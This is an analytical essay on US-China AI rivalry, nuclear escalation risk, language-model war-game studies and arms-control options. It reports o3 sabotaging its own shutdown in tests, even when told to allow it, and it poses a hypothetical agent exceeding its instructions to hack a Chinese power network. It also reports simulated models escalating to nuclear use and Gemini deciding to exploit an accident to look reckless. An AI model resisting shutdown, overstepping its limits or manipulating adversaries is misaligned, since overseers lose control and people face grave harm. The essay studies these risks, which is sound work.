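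AI adds to entanglement by making conventional weapons better at finding and hitting such targets. It could also lead armed forces to share more systems with civilians. If they ran their warning software in commercial data centres, a cyberattack meant only to slow an AI lab might look like an attempt to blind the country before a nuclear strike.

Fearon mentions that the fear of being hacked could help keep the peace. If both sides suspect that hackers are in their systems, neither can be confident that a complicated operation will go as planned, so both have a reason not to start one. This applies mainly before a war, because once fighting has begun, the same doubts could push commanders to use their weapons while they still work.

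### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test what advice AI might give in a crisis. In an early experiment in 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, run invented countries. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, though violent actions remained less common than peaceful ones, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

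Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a more elaborate simulation in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announced intention. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

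At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only about a quarter of the time.

Payne also included accidents. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model about the change. This happened at least once in 86% of the games, and it caused two of the three all-out wars. In one of them, GPT-5.2 had ordered nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets. The models also saw advantages in their own accidents. Gemini reasoned that an accident had probably made it look more reckless than it was, and decided to exploit that impression.

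Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than anything else. In open-ended games it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against the other models. In games that ended on a fixed turn it used them every time and won three-quarters of its matches. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effects of the two. A deadline for winning also differs from having ten minutes to answer a warning. But an adviser that seems cautious in peacetime tests might not stay cautious when time is running out.

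In every game about rising and declining powers, the models produced arguments for acting before the balance shifted. This is weaker evidence for the theory of preventive war than it seems, because Payne had told at least one side in its instructions that the opportunity "may not come again", and the models were partly repeating that.

In a larger and more recent test, models made single decisions. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences about threats to its survival. Each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers in total.

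In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model recommended using a nuclear weapon more than 2% of the time. Of the eight models, two Chinese ones, GLM and DeepSeek, threatened nuclear force most often, while a third, Baidu's ERNIE, was the most restrained. The models made nuclear recommendations about three times as often when advising North Korea as when advising the United States.

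The results seem much less escalatory than Payne's, but part of the difference is that players in Payne's games made repeated choices. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, and two players each made a choice every turn. If each choice had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of such games would still include at least one. The rest of the difference probably comes from the design, since Payne's models were playing to win and had to react to an opponent that was also escalating.

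Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often contradicted themselves. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. An official who asked once would get a confident answer and not know that asking again might have produced the opposite one. Asking several times would take little effort and would reveal the inconsistency. But a consistent model is not necessarily a cautious one, since Gemini was the most consistent and also recommended nuclear use most often.

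### What the simulations cannot show

These experiments measure how language models answer, not how leaders decide. Kennedy and Khrushchev were frightened during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and their fear probably helped them resolve it, but a model playing the head of an invented country has nobody to lose. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which uses models to test theories of war, does not claim that the models behave like human decision-makers or states. Payne calls his own scenarios deliberately artificial and says that nobody proposes letting such models make nuclear decisions.

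Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so they can't say whether 8% or 23% is high. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. But the experts weren't facing a real war either, so their choices in the game may not show how they would act in one.

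The models' answers also depend on the options they're given. When Jensen and colleagues repeated some arms control questions with "none of the above" added, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers. Each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which the original questions hadn't allowed. Language may matter as well. All the prompts were in English, but a Chinese staff officer would presumably ask in Chinese. In another experiment, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

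Newer models have also replaced the ones in these tests, and an army would add its own instructions and secret data. The experiments are therefore more useful for deciding how to test an AI adviser than for predicting what the next one will recommend. They still give governments good reason not to rely on a single answer from a model, or on its good behaviour in calm conditions.

### The pledge to keep humans in control

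In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". All nine nuclear powers except Israel and North Korea have now said something similar. China's 2025 policy paper on arms control goes further and says people should keep control of all weapons systems that use AI.

Donald Trump and Xi discussed the subject again when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin there, and the three countries promised to talk about reducing nuclear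 risks but made no new arms control agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (2026).

The understanding that Bessent described covers more than the 2024 statement, but it may commit the two governments to less, because "involved" is a weaker word than "control". Both armies are also developing drones and defences that have to react in seconds, so a rule that really covered every military decision would forbid much of what they are buying. The narrower 2024 commitment is easier to keep. Neither country has been eager to accept broader ones, and both declined to sign an international declaration on military AI in February 2026. Yuan reports a view among analysts that Beijing wants to keep its options open.

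The nuclear pledge is still worth having because it rules out machines that launch nuclear weapons on their own, the arrangement most likely to turn a software error into a war. China also gives up little by keeping it, because Chinese experts already distrust AI in nuclear command and want people to remain central.

But the pledge covers only the final decision. China Brief notes that a country can use AI for everything from processing warnings to choosing targets while keeping a person in the process. For example, a country would keep its pledge whatever its leader chose, even if the leader had eight minutes left to decide, a screen showing a 97% probability of an attack, and a list of responses that a model had already ranked.

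## Agreements and unilateral steps that could reduce the danger

Conflict over AI could begin because Beijing fears American domination, because neither country knows how advanced the other's AI is, because both feel they have to hurry, or because one misreads the other in a crisis. These causes need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

### Fear of domination

Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from a RAND project, proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Mazarr offers this as an alternative to mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of sabotage is supposed to keep the peace. He argues that mutual assured destruction was stable during the Cold War because neither superpower could strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM would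 make striking first a policy.

The promise is one of four parts of a strategy that Mazarr calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States would also gather better intelligence on AI in China and elsewhere, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and above all make its society and its AI industry harder to hurt. Mazarr also wants Washington to use new AI capabilities with restraint, so that other countries don't conclude it wants to subjugate them.

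That restraint matters more to Beijing than the promise, because a pledge to leave Chinese data centres alone would not limit what the United States could do with its own superintelligence. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem.

Leaders can't easily bind their successors to a promise, or even ensure that they will keep it themselves once they have AGI. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). He meant to be reassuring, but his term ends in January 2029. Agreements can outlast the presidents who make them, but later presidents can withdraw, as the United States did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Xi said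 in 2015 that China did not intend to militarise the islands it was building in the South China Sea, but China later put missiles on them.

A doubtful promise can still be worth having, and the more both sides fear a war, the less they have to trust each other. In the toy model of preventive war, suppose the rising state offers half the stake every year, and the declining state expects to get nothing from next year on if the promise fails. Waiting is then worth 0.5 this year plus 4.5 times the chance that the promise holds. If the losses from war are 2, fighting is worth 3, so the declining state waits only if it gives the promise at least a 56% chance of holding. If the losses are 3.5, a 22% chance is enough.

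Karl Mueller, in an essay in the Perry World House and RAND collection, suggests ways to make such promises more believable. Rewards work best when they continue only as long as both sides behave. Reputations change slowly, and rivals trust actions over words when the two conflict. A country can also reassure a rival by remaining open to punishment, but only if the rival believes it could punish that country severely enough.

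Nuclear weapons meet that last condition better than anything else China has. The most credible American assurance may therefore be to leave China's ability to retaliate intact, for instance by not building missile defences large enough to stop a Chinese second strike. Such defences take years to build and are hard to hide, so Beijing would notice a broken promise in time to respond. Golden Dome, the national missile shield that Trump announced in 2025, is a step away from such an assurance.

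Mueller writes that an AI project shared with American allies might reassure China even if it were not a member, provided it thought the allies would restrain the United States. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do militarily. The government would lose nothing by following this advice, but companies looking for investors have a strong incentive to exaggerate, and the public hears more from them than from officials.

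### Surviving second place

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also from RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) start from the belief that makes the race so dangerous, that whoever reaches AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled forces, so that it avoids disaster however the race turns out. Their strategy doesn't aim to win the race or slow it. The name seems to come from nuclear strategy, where a force that can "ride out" an attack doesn't have to launch on warning.

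Resilience could mean keeping copies of important models and research at several sites, stocking spare transformers, fixing software flaws quickly, and packaging chips outside Taiwan. An attacker would then gain less. A government that expected to survive coming second would also have less reason to cut corners on safety or to strike first. In the assurance game, it could hold back with less trust in its rival, because being the only one to hold back would harm it less.

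The main advantage of this approach is that Washington could start immediately, without China's agreement or verification. Mueller points out in his earlier essay that most measures to protect AI from attack add little offensive power, so they should not frighten a rival much. But a defence against Chinese drones or missiles might, because it could also weaken China's deterrent, and supporters of MAIM would see a newly buried data centre as a sign of a coming bid for dominance. Companies may also refuse to pay for spare capacity, and Mueller notes that the government has only limited influence over them.

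But American resilience mainly calms American fears, not the Chinese fears that are said to make the race intolerable to Beijing. Beijing would relax only if it thought China could withstand an American AGI. For that, it would want missiles that can survive an attack, secure networks and a reliable supply of chips. Washington is trying to deny China the chips and worries about the missiles. If resilience is the right strategy for the United States, Americans should worry less than they do about some of China's efforts to protect itself.

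Mazarr's case for resilience also depends on superintelligence arriving gradually. He expects it to come in many small steps and to advance unevenly, because discoveries need testing and new products need factories. On that view, the main dangers are separate shocks, such as a terrorist's engineered virus or a cyberattack on the power grid, and a well-prepared society can absorb them. If AI instead gave one country decades of progress in a year, preparations for separate shocks might not be enough.

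### Uncertainty about progress

Chips are the easiest part of AI to check. Few factories can make advanced ones, so inspectors could count them as they leave the factory and again when they reach a data centre. Large data centres are hard to hide because of the power and cooling they need. Epoch AI could only roughly estimate the computing power at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, but inspectors inside the building could count the racks.

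Inspectors could also look for large training runs, which need thousands of chips working together for weeks. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If the chips at Huawei's site ran at 40% of their top speed, a run of that size would take about five weeks. On 760 H100s, the limit in America's new remote-access rule, it would take more than ten years. A government that wanted to cheat would therefore need a big hidden site or many small ones linked together.

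That protection weakens as methods improve. If researchers cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds every year, then after three years those 760 chips could match the original run in less than five months. Any limit would have to fall regularly, and inspectors would have to search for smaller and smaller sites.

Even an exact count of chips would not show what they were running, or whether somebody had copied a model's weights. The same chips can run a thousand copies of a model whether they are doing AI research or answering customers, so an intelligence explosion might look like a rise in ordinary chatbot use.

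Closer inspection could reveal trade secrets and military weaknesses. To learn what an AI model was for, an inspector would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owners used it. An inspector at a nuclear power station, by contrast, learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. They conclude that an agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would not work.

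Their objection is strongest against rules about what a model can do or how a government may use it. It is weaker against limits on hardware, because an inspector can count racks and read electricity meters without seeing any code, though the inspector also learns much less that way.

Vaynman and Volpe propose keeping military systems distinguishable from civilian ones instead of trying to control AI itself. In the 1960s, for example, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos in remote areas, while the space launchers stayed above ground, which made them easy to tell apart. Governments made these changes for other reasons, but the changes also made arms control easier. Armed forces could similarly run their AI on separate hardware and isolated networks, or build in markers and safety features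 that inspectors could recognise.

An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set these standards. Vaynman and Volpe think that one country could not impose them alone, and that an agreement between Washington and Beijing would leave out too many other governments and firms. Companies might join to win government contracts, keep access to markets, or get public help with the costs.

This could make it harder to disguise an armed drone ship as a cargo vessel. It would do little about the claim's central fear, because a civilian company's research could produce a superintelligence that threatens China before any army has adopted it. Vaynman and Volpe assume that the major powers will reach important milestones at about the same time and that breakthroughs will be fairly public. If both assumptions hold, China has much less to fear anyway.

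Talks can also help governments learn about each other's AI. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably expect to learn something too. Stokes, in the report for CNAS, wants such talks to cover AGI itself.

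### Pressure to race

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants American law to slow the leading labs at the point where an intelligence explosion would begin, though he opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

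Whether the United States could accept the wait depends on China. The best public Chinese models are about three months behind. If Chinese labs continued at full speed while an American lab stopped work, a single 90-day wait would erase nearly the whole lead. In practice the American lab would lose less, because it could keep working with its older models. A 12-month lead, the low end of what Anthropic wants, would cover four such waits even if the lab stopped work during each one. The plan therefore needs either a much longer American lead or a similar delay in China.

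Tighter chip controls, which Anthropic supports, might provide a longer lead, but they would also give Beijing more reason to fear being left behind for good. Matching delays would avoid that, and two or three months is a modest wait to ask of a rival. But the delays would govern what a lab does with a model it already has, which is one of the hardest things to check from outside. Evaluators inside an American lab could check it, but Beijing would have to trust them, and Washington seems very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into Anthropic's offices.

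The plan also has domestic critics. Axios reported that David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company would benefit from rules it helped write. Anthropic does have an interest in the outcome, but so do companies that would rather not wait.

In their NIPP paper, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject negotiated limits altogether. They expect China to cheat on any AI rules while Americans obey them. They argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, which doesn't suit AI because the same model can write a legal brief or help with a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. They also warn that sharing technology in the name of governance can spread it to weapons programmes, as sometimes happened after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech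 in 1953.

Instead, they want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking machines, software and expertise as completely as possible, and to develop AI as fast as they can. They cite estimates that the West's control over these supplies will last another five to ten years.

History partly supports them. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it but secretly ran an enormous programme to make such weapons. But the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had inspections, and the two superpowers destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. Russia later broke that treaty too. The United States detected the violation and withdrew in 2019, but by then the treaty had kept those missiles out of Europe for many years.

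Dodge and Hochberg say that inspections and ceilings can't work for computing time, but this conflicts with their own policy, which requires Washington to control chips worldwide, including those that Chinese firms rent over the internet. If American officials can do that without Beijing's help, inspectors with Beijing's permission could do it better. Chips made in China would be the difficult part, but export controls don't cover those either.

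They also cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. They take this as a sign that AI is developing "a mind of their own", in layman's terms, but still recommend going as quickly as possible, which would leave developers less time to fix the problem. (Claude 4.7 largely wrote this part of the paper, which also contains the argument about verification, and the two authors edited it, as a note at the end explains.)

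Dodge and Hochberg's objections are most convincing against agreements that nobody can check, such as a bare promise to stop training large models, because an honest country would lose a great deal by keeping such a promise alone. The objections are much weaker against hotlines or resilience, which give a cheating country little to exploit. Dodge and Hochberg also acknowledge that states will go to war over interests they value highly enough, but they don't consider whether cutting China off completely could create such an interest.

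### Misreading in a crisis

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirming this. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* counted the start of institutions to deal with shared vulnerabilities among the summit's profound but less noticed achievements. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, wrote that the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic talks.

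The United States and China first held the dialogue in September, during the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China's state broadcaster CCTV reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it in New York. Chinese officials called it the first such dialogue, although the Biden administration had held AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024.

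Bessent and He are senior enough to take a problem straight to their leaders. But they also negotiate over tariffs and minerals, so a trade dispute could interrupt the AI talks, perhaps as early as January, when the trade truce expires.

When Xi visited Washington later in September, the two governments formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline and quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one has "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese one has "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) uses the White House's name for the talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".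 A Chinese official who took the administration's term for AI literally might think the Americans believed they were close to building superintelligence.

The White House said the next exchange would take place by November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri, writing for the Chinese news site Caixin, still described the meeting as upcoming, and neither government appears to have said since then that it took place. Abiri suggests that the two sides discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a sensible next topic, because both governments already have reasons to want safe products and neither would have to reveal how advanced its labs are.

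The incident channel could be more useful than the dialogue in an emergency. Suppose an American company's AI agent went beyond its instructions and broke into a Chinese power company's network during a standoff over Taiwan. Chinese officials might mistake this for the start of an American attack. A quick call explaining what had happened, with technical records that Chinese engineers could check, might stop them from retaliating. But the published announcements don't define an incident or specify who would answer the call or how quickly.

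A crisis channel also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Chinese officials have sometimes withheld contact to show displeasure. This is a reason to have engineers and duty officers run the channel and test it every month, since they would be more likely to answer during a quarrel between their leaders.

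The understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen may be narrower than it first sounded. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. That would not cover an action by a single drone or patrol boat, which could easily start a crisis near Taiwan. Bessent added that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two governments are evidently willing to talk about AI while competing over it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

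### Rules for the whole world

China has proposed global institutions as well as bilateral talks. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan and suggested a World AI Cooperation Organization. The proposals covered international cooperation, technology sharing and governance. Dodge and Hochberg interpret them as an attempt to write the rules for AI, compete with the British and American AI safety institutes, and obtain foreign technology.

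Beijing would benefit from technology sharing, since it is behind. It also presents itself as the more cooperative power. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes it as courting other countries with open-source AI, and *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reported another such appeal in November. None of this shows that the offers are insincere. Washington could easily test them by proposing that both countries exchange figures on their largest data centres. Each could then check the other's figures against its own satellite images.

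In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor would have to see it through. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years to negotiate even though both superpowers wanted it. Countries are unlikely to agree within a year on inspections that Washington opposes, but they might agree on what counts as a serious AI incident and whom to tell about one. American and Chinese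 officials need the same definitions for the channel they are setting up.
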